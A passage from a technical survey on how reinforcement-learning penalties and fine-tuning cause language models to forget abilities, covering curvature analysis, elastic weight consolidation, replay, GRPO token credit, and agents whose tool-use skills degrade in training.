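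In a toy model with two weights, the loss on the old task has a curvature of 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second. A reward raises both weights by 0.0505, and the corresponding penalty lowers both by the same amount. If both weights start at their best values for the old task, either update raises its loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}(100 + 1) \times 0.0505^2 = 0.129$. If the first weight instead starts 0.02 below its best value, the gradient of that loss is $(-2, 0)$, and the first-order change in the loss is −0.101 for the reward and +0.101 for the penalty.

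| Starting point of the old ability | Rise in old loss after the reward | Rise in old loss after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At its optimum | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| First weight 0.02 too low | 0.028 | 0.230 |
| First weight 0.02 too high | 0.230 | 0.028 |

If an old ability starts a small distance from the optimum, one update can do eight times as much harm as the other. The side it starts on determines which update does more harm, and there is no general reason to expect the penalty to be more harmful to an ability unrelated to the training task.

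### Where the approximation fails

Pretraining minimizes the average loss over a huge mixture of text. Even if the average gradient were exactly zero at the end, the gradients for individual abilities might not be, because a gradient for Portuguese could cancel an opposite one for legal prose. An update could then improve one ability and harm the other through the first-order term. Developers also usually stop pretraining while the loss is still falling slowly, so even the average gradient is usually not exactly zero.

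The approximation also requires small steps. Third-order terms change sign with the advantage, so the equality between rewards and penalties weakens as steps grow. A quadratic approximation also can't capture the "weight cliffs" French describes, regions where even a short move radically disrupts earlier learning.

Even so, curvature has some value for predicting forgetting in language models. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) derives a limit on forgetting from the largest curvature of the first task's loss and the distance the weights move during training on the second task. It estimates the curvature from 50 training examples for each of several safety and capability tasks. High curvature could explain why models forgot safety tasks more readily, and models forgot less of SaferDialogues, a safety task with lower curvature. With so few tasks, though, the match could be a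 coincidence.

Repeated steps are the most important complication, because after the first one the old ability is no longer at its optimum. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) works out what each further update $\Delta_t$ adds to the old loss. Besides its own gradient and curvature terms, there is a cross-term with the sum of all earlier updates:

$$\Big(\sum_{\tau<t} \Delta_\tau\Big)^{\!\top} H_{\text{old}}\, \Delta_t$$

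This term changes sign when the new update changes sign. In the two-weight example, a second identical step raises the damage from 0.129 to 0.515, while a second step in the opposite direction brings it back to zero. In general, $n$ identical steps do $n^2$ times the damage of one, while $n$ steps in unrelated directions do about $n$ times as much. The damage from a long run therefore depends heavily on whether its updates keep pointing in the same direction.

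### Elastic weight consolidation

If the curvature term measures the damage, training can include it as a cost. The model then minimizes

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H_{\text{old}}\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the starting weights and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The Hessian is expensive to compute for a large network, so Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, replace it with the Fisher information:

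$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\big]$$

Here $x$ comes from the old task's data and $y$ from the model's own predictions. The entry $F_i$ on the diagonal is the average squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to weight $i$. It is large if a small change in that weight changes the predictions a lot. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose it because it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, requires only first derivatives, and never gives a negative cost to moving away. Using the diagonal entries alone, they obtain elastic weight consolidation (EWC):

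$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for the weights that matter more.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues reached this formula from probability theory. Treat the weights as unknown quantities, and ask which values are most probable given both the old and the new data. If the two sets of data are independent, Bayes' rule gives

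$$\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}, D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new task. The second contains everything the old data implies about the weights, so training could in principle use it in place of the old data. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large network, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell curve for each weight, centered on $\theta_i^*$ with variance $1/F_i$. Up to a constant, the logarithm of each curve is $-\tfrac{1}{2}F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$, which is minus the EWC penalty for that weight with $\lambda = 1$. The more precisely the old data determined a weight, the narrower its curve and the more EWC penalizes changing it.

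Suppose the importances $F_i$ in the two-weight model are 100 and 1, and the new task's gradient is $(1, 1)$, meaning that raising either weight helps the new task equally. For one small step, the best trade-off between gain and damage is to move each weight by

$$\Delta_i = \frac{g_i}{\lambda F_i}$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the weights move by 0.001 and 0.1. The first-order gain on the new task is their sum, 0.101. Moving both weights by 0.0505 would give the same gain but would do far more damage to the old task.

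| | First weight | Second weight | Gain on new task | Cost to old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal movement | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | 0.101 | 0.129 |
| Importance-weighted movement | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.005 |

The importance-weighted step does about one twenty-fifth of the damage, even though it moves the weights 40% further overall, so how far the weights move is a poor measure of harm. A penalty reverses the direction of every movement but does the same damage to the old task.

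For small weight changes $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the starting model's predictions and the new ones is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information measured on the same prompts. Penalizing changes in important weights therefore has nearly the same effect at first as penalizing changes in outputs. This also makes it less surprising that KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues.

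### What the diagonal leaves out

The full Fisher matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with seven billion weights would need $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The diagonal needs only seven billion, but it treats weights as independent, and in a network one change often compensates for another. Suppose two weights each have an importance of 100 and the entry linking them is 99. Raising both by a small amount $a$ increases the old task's loss by about $199a^2$, whereas raising one and lowering the other increases it by only about $a^2$. The diagonal gives $100a^2$ in both cases, so EWC would penalize the first change too little and the second too much.

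Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the diagonal Fisher estimates by adding random noise to the weights of networks that had each learned one Atari game. Noise did less harm when concentrated on weights with low Fisher values than when spread evenly, so the estimates carry information about which weights matter. But noise confined to weights that should have had no effect on the output did as much harm as noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that the method overstates the certainty that some weights don't matter.

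In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used an image generator small enough that they could compare the diagonal of the Fisher matrix with the full matrix. The diagonal had a relative error close to 1, about as bad as a matrix of zeros. This result may not hold for language models, because image generators of this type have an unusually simple Fisher matrix in which one direction dominates.

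EWC also assumes that weights good for both tasks exist near the old ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues consider this likely, since a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well. They found some support in networks that learned to recognize handwritten digits with scrambled pixels. When two tasks differed only in how a small patch was scrambled, their Fisher matrices overlapped in every layer. When the scrambling covered most of the image, the networks used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output. The assumption can fail after a large change of task. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) reports that EWC did not preserve a model's earlier reconstruction accuracy after training moved on to tumour scans.

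### Data that represent the old abilities

A Fisher value measures a weight's importance only for the data used to compute it. If those data contain no Portuguese, the weights that matter only for Portuguese get values near zero, and EWC barely restricts changes to them. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the Fisher information relative to a reference distribution that represents the abilities to keep, and estimates it from a small sample.

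The sample can be small if the old task is narrow. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 images were enough for a stable estimate on CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures in ten classes. A language model's abilities are far more varied, so a sample large enough to estimate a weight's average importance may still miss a rare language or programming library.

Zhao and colleagues also continued pretraining without protection, on medical text chosen by its loss. Fisher values fell mainly on the weights where they had been high, while low values barely changed. This is consistent with overwriting, but a lower Fisher value only means that the output has become less sensitive to a weight, so the values alone can't establish that the model has lost an ability.

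### Replay

Replay mixes old material into new training, as McClelland and colleagues did with the penguin. Each batch of old examples provides a direct estimate of the old task's gradient at the current weights, and the update combines the two gradients:

$$\Delta = -\eta\,(g_{\text{new}} + \alpha\, g_{\text{old}})$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight given to old material. If the old ability starts at its optimum, its average gradient is zero and replay initially has no effect on average. Once training has moved the weights by a total of $\theta - \theta^*$, the old gradient is approximately $H_{\text{old}}(\theta - \theta^*)$. This is exactly the gradient of the curvature penalty from which EWC starts. After the equal movement in the two-weight example, the old gradient is $(5.05, 0.05)$, so replay pulls the first weight back a hundred times as hard as the second.

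Replay thus supplies the old-task gradient that EWC approximates. It accounts for interactions between weights, which EWC's diagonal approximation omits, and for changes in curvature during training. It also works for abilities that don't start at an optimum, because it includes the old-task gradient from the first step. The EWC penalty has zero gradient at the starting weights, so it can't counter a first-order increase in old-task loss there.

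Replay, like EWC, needs representative data, and it adds computation and sampling noise to every update. Wolfe, in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, points out that the earlier training data for language models is vast and much of it is not public. French's review describes an early method for replay without the original data. In 1995 Robins fed random inputs into a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these "pseudopatterns" into later training. They preserved old knowledge less well than the original examples but much better than no replay. A language model can produce more realistic substitutes because it can generate text that approximates its own pretraining data (*Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026).

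A related method removes the part of a new update that lies along stored gradients from old tasks. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) shows that this eliminates the first-order change for the tasks those gradients represent. The curvature damage remains, and removing all overlap also gives up any benefit the new task would have had for the old one. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) therefore proposes removing only the directions in which the tasks conflict.

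### Predictions for negative updates

For shared steps, the sign of the update matters. Take the correct search query $q$ from the failed pump attempt, and let the old loss be $-\log \pi_\theta(q)$. The penalty on the attempt includes a push of $-\eta|A|\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q)$, and this part alone changes the old loss by

$$\eta\,|A|\;\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q)\big\|^2$$

to first order. A squared length can't be negative, so the penalty's direct effect is always to make the query less likely, and a reward would do the reverse. Successful attempts with the same query can offset this loss, and it is small when the query was nearly certain. Penalties should therefore do most harm to correct steps that the model was unsure about and that rarely appear in its successes.

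When an unrelated ability is near its optimum, the damage from a single update depends only on the update's size. GRPO gives rewards and penalties different sizes, and curvature damage grows with the square of the advantage. In a group of $G$ attempts with a success rate of $p$, the squared advantages sum to $G(1-p)$ for the successes and $Gp$ for the failures. If all attempts had gradients of similar length in unrelated directions, penalties would cause a share $p$ of the damage, which is a quarter when 2 of 8 attempts succeed and three quarters when 6 do. Rewards on hard prompts would then damage unrelated abilities as much as penalties on easy ones.

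Real attempts at one prompt have much in common, so their effects on the weights don't simply add up. If the rewards together move the weights by $P$ and the penalties by $N$, the curvature damage is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}P^\top H_{\text{old}} P + \tfrac{1}{2}N^\top H_{\text{old}} N + P^\top H_{\text{old}} N$$

When the two movements partly oppose each other along the directions that matter to the old ability, the last term is negative, so removing the penalties could increase the damage. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* found that rewards and penalties nearly cancelled in GRPO, but measured this only along the direction of the model's final answers. It is unknown whether they also cancel along the directions that matter for translation.

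Over many steps, rewards and penalties can again differ in their effects, even on unrelated abilities. Penalties on a fixed, off-policy dataset don't fade as rewards do, so they can keep moving the weights in the same direction, and the damage then grows with the square of the number of steps. The theory therefore predicts the greatest losses from long training on old failures. For short on-policy runs that move the weights equally far, it gives no general reason to expect penalties to damage the model's Portuguese more than rewards do.

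## Single-update measurements of correct steps inside failed answers

Penalizing a failed answer makes the correct steps in it less likely, but successful answers to the same question often contain the same steps and make them more likely again. To measure the net effect, researchers compare the model's probabilities before and after a single update.

### When the pushes cancel

As in the pump example, if every token has equal weight, GRPO applies no net update to an opening that all attempts share, because the advantages in a group sum to zero.

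Dividing by answer length breaks this balance. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) describes GRPO as averaging the loss over the tokens in each attempt and then over the attempts. Each token in an attempt of $T_i$ tokens has a weight of $A_i/T_i$, and the weights on a shared token rarely sum to zero across attempts. Suppose the two successful pump attempts have 400 tokens each and the six failures have 800. The successes push a shared opening up by 2 × 1.73 / 400 = 0.0087 and the failures push it down by 6 × 0.58 / 800 = 0.0043, so the opening gains probability. It would lose probability if the successes were longer than the failures, but failures are usually longer. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which failed attempts were on average 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones.

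Equal token weights have a different drawback for wording that recurs throughout an answer. A phrase that appears once every 100 tokens would occur 8 times in the two successes and 48 times in the six failures. If the network treats all its occurrences alike, the phrase is pushed up by 13.9 and down by 27.7. Dividing by length would remove this imbalance, so neither weighting protects both the shared opening and the recurring phrase. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the general result that, with equal token weights and a baseline averaged over a whole batch, the total push is proportional to the covariance between reward and length, which is negative when failures are longer.

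Cancellation also weakens when attempts word the same step differently. Suppose all eight pump attempts search the catalogue correctly, but three of the failed attempts use a different query from the other five. With equal token weights, the more common query gets a net push of 3.46 − 1.73 = +1.73 and the less common one gets −1.73, although both are equally good.

The pushes on the two queries could still partly cancel if the network treated them as similar. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, derive when this happens. To first order, training on token $k$ changes the log-probability of token $j$ in proportion to $A_k$ times the inner product of their gradients. For the network's last layer, that inner product splits into two factors:

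$$\langle g_j, g_k \rangle = \langle h_j, h_k \rangle \, \langle e_j, e_k \rangle$$

The hidden state $h_j$ is the vector from which the model computes the logits for token $j$. The prediction error $e_j$ is a vector whose entry is $1-p_j$ for the token the model chose and minus the predicted probability for every other token. If $j$ and $k$ are the same word, the error factor is approximately $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$, which is 0.25 when both had a probability of 0.5 and 0.0001 when both had 0.99. For different words, the factor is usually close to zero. So pushes carry over mainly between identical words that the model was unsure about, and a paraphrase with different words gets little protection.

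Cheng and colleagues tested how tokens in an update affect the probability of another token by deleting some of them and comparing the result with the full update. Randomly chosen tokens raised the other token's probability about half the time, as expected by chance. Tokens that matched the other token and that the model had been unsure about raised its probability 75% of the time.

They also recorded how every token's log-probability changed in single GRPO updates on mathematics problems. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, so many tokens in failed answers became more likely. This mostly stopped when they trained on successes alone. To see whether the update favored useful tokens, they sampled some tokens and had the model finish the problem repeatedly from just before and just after each one. Tokens that had gained probability contributed more to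 success than those that had lost it, even within failed answers. The average difference was only a few thousandths in success rate, so many useful tokens could still have lost probability.

The effects of successes and failures must also fall in the same update to cancel properly. Training software often splits a batch at random into several mini-batches and updates the model after each. If four failed pump attempts land in one mini-batch without a success, their shared opening gets a push of −2.31, and the opposing push comes only after the model has changed. Cheng and colleagues kept all attempts at a question in the same mini-batch. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 50.2% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 37.8% to 42.3% for a seven-billion-parameter model. The larger model's training had collapsed under random splitting, so part of its gain came from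 avoiding the collapse.

### Training without a group

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR* that, beyond supplying a baseline, the underlying function of the group of attempts at each question is to prevent false penalties. With only one attempt per question, there is no successful attempt to offset the penalty on a failed attempt's correct steps. They replace this protection with negative token filtering, which cancels the penalty on tokens in failed attempts that the model had given very high probability. Each of these tokens would have received only a small update, but a long answer contains a great many of them.

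With one attempt per question, this method averaged 35.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for GRPO with groups of 16. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, it succeeded in 86.3% of unfamiliar games, compared with 76.8% for GRPO with groups of 8.

Hu and colleagues found that training can work without the group or the filter. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on either 128 questions with one attempt each or 32 questions with four attempts each, using the same loss and data. Over 30 evaluations on competition mathematics, the single-attempt version scored 0.43 points higher on average, less than the typical change from one evaluation to the next. This is possibly because advantages still summed to zero across the whole batch. Rewards and penalties could then cancel for wording common to many questions, but not for a step specific to one question. Any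 remaining false penalties were either small or offset by the benefit of training on four times as many questions.

### Correct answers before and after one update

Deng and colleagues measured how penalties affect complete correct answers. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with questions from AIME, a harder competition. They sampled eight attempts at each question and kept the question only if some succeeded and others failed. Starting from the original weights each time, they applied one GRPO update with penalties and one without, and compared how each changed the log-probability of the correct answers.

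With penalties, the DeepSeek model became less likely to give its correct answers on a significant share of the questions. For the two Qwen models, correct answers became only slightly more likely on many questions. Without penalties, the gains were substantially larger, often several times as large on the questions where GRPO had achieved least. Deng and colleagues call the effect "lazy likelihood displacement", a term that covers both falls and rises that are too small. Deng and several of the same co-authors later reported it in agents that use search engines. On some questions, however, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's correct answers gained more likelihood with penalties than without.

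The smallest gains came on questions where the failures were nearly correct. In the worst case for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model had to count the points where the graph of a quadratic function crosses two of its reflections. It handled the first reflection correctly but missed the single crossing with the second, and answered 20 instead of 21. In the DeepSeek model's worst case, the failed attempt reached the correct answer of 770 several times, then kept rechecking until it hit the length limit. One of the examples for Qwen2.5-0.5B had the right answer in the wrong format.

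Each pair of updates started from the same weights and used the same attempts, so the penalties must have caused the difference. This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of two long training runs, but each pair covers only one update on one question. The measured answers were also the ones that the update was rewarding, and removing penalties that work against those rewards will usually let the answers' probabilities rise faster. A smaller rise is not a loss of ability, and the probability of a whole answer does not show which of its steps were affected. Because the researchers reset the model after every question, the experiment can't show whether the effects accumulate or whether later successes reverse them. The researchers also did not measure the effects on other questions or unrelated abilities.

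### Why near misses do the most harm

Deng and colleagues also prove a theorem that links the effect to similar hidden states. A correct answer's log-probability grows more slowly as this quantity increases:

$$a^- \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \langle e_k, e_{k'}\rangle \langle h_k, h_{k'}\rangle \;-\; a^+ \sum_{k}\sum_{k''} \langle e_k, e_{k''}\rangle \langle h_k, h_{k''}\rangle$$

Here $k$ runs over the tokens of that correct answer, $k'$ over the tokens of all failed answers, and $k''$ over the tokens of all correct answers to the question. $a^-$ and $a^+$ are the sizes of the advantages for failed and correct answers. Each term contains the same product of hidden states and prediction errors as in Cheng and colleagues' analysis. Failed answers therefore do the most harm when their hidden states and prediction errors resemble those of a correct answer, as they do when the failed answer is nearly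 correct.

The error factor can also be negative, in which case the penalty helps. Suppose that after "37 × 48 =" the model gives the correct product, 1,776, a probability of 0.6, 1,676 a probability of 0.3 and a third product the remaining 0.1. The error factor for the right and wrong products is −0.6 − 0.3 + 0.46 = −0.44, so penalizing 1,676 makes 1,776 more likely. Penalizing a failed attempt can therefore be useful at the wrong product but harmful at the correct search before it.

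The proof assumes that hidden states can change independently of the network's architecture, which is not true of a real model. To test whether the quantity is still useful, Deng and colleagues ranked questions by it and by the measured change in probability. For the DeepSeek model, five of the ten questions with the smallest gains were also in the top ten by this quantity, compared with six for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Random rankings would have matched on about two.

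### How much of a failed answer is correct

In long solutions, the first mistake often comes late. Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to find the first error in failed solutions to math problems, counting each passage between line breaks as a step. More than 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step. If Gemini located the errors accurately, penalizing a solution whose first error came that late also penalizes at least 50 steps that contain no mistake.

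Protecting an error-free opening isn't always worthwhile, though. Yang and colleagues took problems that a four-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all of 128 attempts, and let it continue from the error-free openings of its failed solutions. It succeeded 0.07% of the time, compared with 0.10% when it started from scratch. Making these openings less likely would therefore have done little harm to the model's performance on those problems. When a correction replaced the first wrong step, the success rate rose to 1.56%. The model wrote the correction itself after comparing its attempt with a reference solution.

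GRPO applies no penalty when every answer in a group fails, and such groups made up more than 80% of groups at the start of training on a set of Olympiad-level problems.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to finetune the model on the error-free opening followed by the correction, which makes the opening more likely instead of less. This finetuning and the further reinforcement learning that followed it together raised the model's score on a benchmark of International Mathematical Olympiad problems by about 14 points.

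*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) compares artificial near misses with more natural failures by adding each to groups in which every attempt succeeded. Replacing only the final answer of a correct solution produced worse average results on eight benchmarks than asking the model to write a wrong solution from scratch. This fits the view that near misses are poor choices to penalize, but it doesn't show that penalizing them damages the model. When a failure shares its reasoning with a success, the penalty for one and the reward for the other may mostly cancel, leaving little to learn from.

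### Sparing the shared steps

Deng and colleagues use their theorem to decide which penalties to weaken. Their method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), gives each token in a failed answer a score for how much its penalty would hold back the group's correct answers:

$$s_{k'} = \sum_{k} \langle e_k, e_{k'}\rangle \langle h_k, h_{k'}\rangle$$

The sum covers every token in every correct answer to the question. NTHR weakens the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold, which is based on how strongly the correct answers support one another. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30 and left out 29. High-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belonged to the correct part of the reasoning.

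The first test of NTHR used single updates that removed the penalty from the selected tokens entirely. On every question, correct answers gained more probability than under ordinary GRPO. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly, so most of the benefit came from NTHR's choice of tokens.

The full training runs multiplied the penalty on selected tokens by $2\,|0.5-p|$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeeded. This removes the penalty when half the attempts succeed but leaves three quarters of it when seven of eight do. The method therefore gives less protection on easy questions, where GRPO penalizes each failure most heavily. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

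| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler (harder problems) | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The averages all favor NTHR, but they depend heavily on small benchmarks. One of the five, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, and each model answered each question once. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH, one extra correct answer on AIME accounts for most of the 0.8-point gain.

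Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% when trained on MATH without any penalties, 1.3 points below GRPO, though about half of that difference comes from one AIME question. Weakening the penalty on every token of the failed answers, instead of only the selected ones, gave 40.0%. In the single-update test, removing the penalties had made the probability of sampled correct answers rise faster, so a faster rise doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate model.

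*ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also weakens penalties on tokens that resemble those in correct answers, but it compares only their hidden states. For each question, it finds the 64 main directions along which the hidden states of correct answers vary, then measures how much of each token's hidden state in a failed answer lies outside those directions. Tokens with less outside them get a weaker penalty.

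ResRL also reduces rewards to a tenth of their usual weight, so a comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of sparing shared steps. A better comparison is with negative sample reinforcement (NSR), a method from Zhu and colleagues, which Lin and colleagues ran in a version that reduces rewards without protecting particular tokens. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Model | GRPO | NSR | ResRL |
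|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

In a test of function calling, which resembles the pump task, ResRL scored 41.3% on multi-turn tasks, compared with 36.4% for NSR. It did worse than NSR on one of the two sets of single-turn tasks, scoring 78.1% compared with 80.2%. These are final scores, so they don't establish that ResRL improved results by protecting the shared steps.

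Comparing only hidden states can also weaken the penalty on the mistake itself. A model that has just written "37 × 48 =" is in nearly the same state whether it next writes 1,776 or 1,676, so ResRL could reduce the penalty on the wrong product. NTHR's score also includes the prediction error, which is negative for this pair of tokens and so favors keeping the penalty.

Hu and colleagues tried a simpler rule based on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. In failed attempts at terminal tasks, 72% of the annotated mistakes were among the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. They therefore trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool, penalizing only the highest-entropy tokens in each failure. Penalizing 90% of the tokens gave a best average accuracy of 39.4%, compared with 37.0% for penalizing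 all of them. Accuracy fell to 32.2% when they penalized only 20%, and to 13.1% when they penalized none. High entropy also does not reliably identify which correct steps need protection, because correct choices that the model was unsure about are the most exposed to a penalty, and this rule is most likely to leave that penalty in place.

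## Training runs in which agents lose tool use or recovery skills

Only full training runs can show whether small losses in correct steps add up until the model gets worse at a skill it needs. Agents are useful for studying this because software can check many of their steps, such as whether a program runs or returns an error.

### Tool calls that fail more often

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a run that trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. In each turn, the model either wrote code and saw the result or gave its final answer. The run used problems from DAPO-Math and a multi-turn version of GRPO that scored only the final answer. Validation accuracy peaked at 39.0% after 200 steps and then fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% scored by a tool-free reference.

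| | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that used the tool | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Tool calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Tool calls per correct attempt | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Tool calls per failed attempt | 1.13 | 2.03 |

The model used the tool about as often as before, but its code failed more often. The paper attributes the decline to the total credit on tool calls, which is the sum of the advantages on all their tokens.

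This version of GRPO counts an attempt's reward once for every turn when it computes the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the correct attempts in a group contain $M^+$ turns in total and the failed ones $M^-$. With rewards of 1 and 0, each correct attempt gets an advantage of $\sqrt{M^-/M^+}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{M^+/M^-}$. If correct attempts average $\bar m^+$ tool-call tokens per turn and failures average $\bar m^-$, the total credit on tool calls is

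$$M^+\bar m^+\sqrt{\frac{M^-}{M^+}} \;-\; M^-\bar m^-\sqrt{\frac{M^+}{M^-}} \;=\; \sqrt{M^+M^-}\,\big(\bar m^+-\bar m^-\big)$$

The total is negative exactly when failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones. The success rate affects the size of the total but not its sign.

For example, suppose 6 of 8 attempts succeed, each with one tool call of 50 tokens followed by an answer. The two failures each make five such calls before answering. Both sets contain 12 turns, so the advantage is +1 for successes and −1 for failures. The successes contain 300 tool-call tokens and the failures 500, so the advantages summed over these tokens total −200, even though three quarters of the attempts succeeded. Counting by turns still reduces the penalty on long failures compared with ordinary GRPO, which counts each attempt once and would use advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, for a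 total of about −690.

### Length and retries

The algorithm then averages over all tokens, which gives long attempts more weight. If every turn in the example has 200 tokens, the group has 4,800 tokens and the credit per token is −200 / 4,800 = −0.042. If each attempt had equal weight instead, the average would be (6 × 0.125 − 2 × 0.208) / 8 = +0.042, because tool calls make up 12.5% of each correct attempt and 20.8% of each failed one. The attempts and advantages are the same in both calculations, but the weighting reverses the sign.

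In the DAPO-Math run, the total credit on tool calls was negative in 80.8% of the 500 batches under the token weighting used in training. It would have been negative in only 8.2% if the same attempts had been weighted equally.

Retries make failed attempts longer. The model called the tool again in the next turn 11.9% of the time when its first call succeeded and 89.4% of the time when its first call failed. The median attempt continued for another 107 tokens after a successful first call and 2,048 after a failed one. If a retry works but the final answer is still wrong, the working code gets the same penalty as the broken code.

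### Cause or symptom?

Failed attempts already contained more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones in 173 of the first 200 batches, while accuracy was rising. The average difference then grew from 24 tokens per turn to 122. That growth may have contributed to the decline, but it could also have resulted from it, since code that fails more often leads to more retries.

The negative total credit on tool-call tokens also doesn't explain why the code got worse. An equal penalty on every on-policy sample cancels out on average, and a negative average advantage on these tokens is largely such a penalty. Once the model has started a call, almost anything it writes next receives the same penalty, so the penalty shouldn't favor broken code over working code. It could make the model less likely to start a call, because attempts without one don't receive it. However, the model kept calling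 the tool and wrote worse code. Sampling noise or squeezing at rare tokens might have damaged the code, but the total credit doesn't measure either.

The paper recalculates the credit for batches from the original run and finds that weighting every attempt equally would have made the total positive in most of them. The most direct test would be to repeat the run with equal weighting, which the paper doesn't do. It also finds more tool-call tokens per turn in failures at step 300 on three other training collections, including MATH. In the paper's main comparison on MATH, a three-billion-parameter model trained with the same multi-turn GRPO averaged 39.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 36.4% for tool-free GRPO. Negative credit therefore doesn't always make a model perform worse than one without tools.

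### A remedy with three parts

The proposed remedy is Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA). Its first part, Advantage Projection, raises the advantage of every tool-call token in a group by the same amount, just enough that their total is no longer negative. In the example, the 800 tool-call tokens have an average advantage of −0.25, so the method adds 0.25 to each. Tokens in correct attempts then get +1.25 and those in failed attempts get −0.75, so failures are still penalized but the total is zero.

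Decision Contrast compares the average rewards of attempts at the same prompt with and without the tool. It then adjusts the advantages of the tokens that begin a tool call or a direct answer, in favor of whichever earned the higher average reward. Supervised Replay stores tool calls from earlier correct attempts and trains the model to reproduce them.

The paper removed one part at a time while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH:

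| Training method | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Multi-turn GRPO | 28.6% |
| TACA | 33.2% |
| TACA without Advantage Projection | 30.3% |
| TACA without Decision Contrast | 30.6% |
| TACA without Supervised Replay | 30.2% |

Only Advantage Projection directly corrects the negative total. Removing it lowers the score by 3.0 points, but removing Supervised Replay lowers the score by the same amount while leaving all the penalties unchanged. The paper doesn't test Advantage Projection by itself, and each result comes from one training seed. The paper also doesn't report a TACA run on DAPO-Math, so it's unknown whether TACA would have prevented the decline there.

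TACA also improved average accuracy from 39.9% to 43.5% for the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 42.6% to 46.0% for a seven-billion-parameter one, and from 13.6% to 15.2% for a small Llama model. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. The average unit-test score on programming problems rose from 42.0 to 53.7, although more than half of that gain came from one of the four problem sources.

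A model can also stop using a tool without losing any reward in training. In the same experiments, a comparison method called ReTool used Python in only 1.5% of attempts over the first 100 steps, compared with 75.8% for TACA, yet their training accuracies were almost equal, at 49.2% and 48.1%. The methods differed on the benchmarks, where ReTool averaged 28.6%. Low tool use is weak evidence of damage from penalties, because the agent may have learned to earn the reward without the tool.

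### The collapse of search agents

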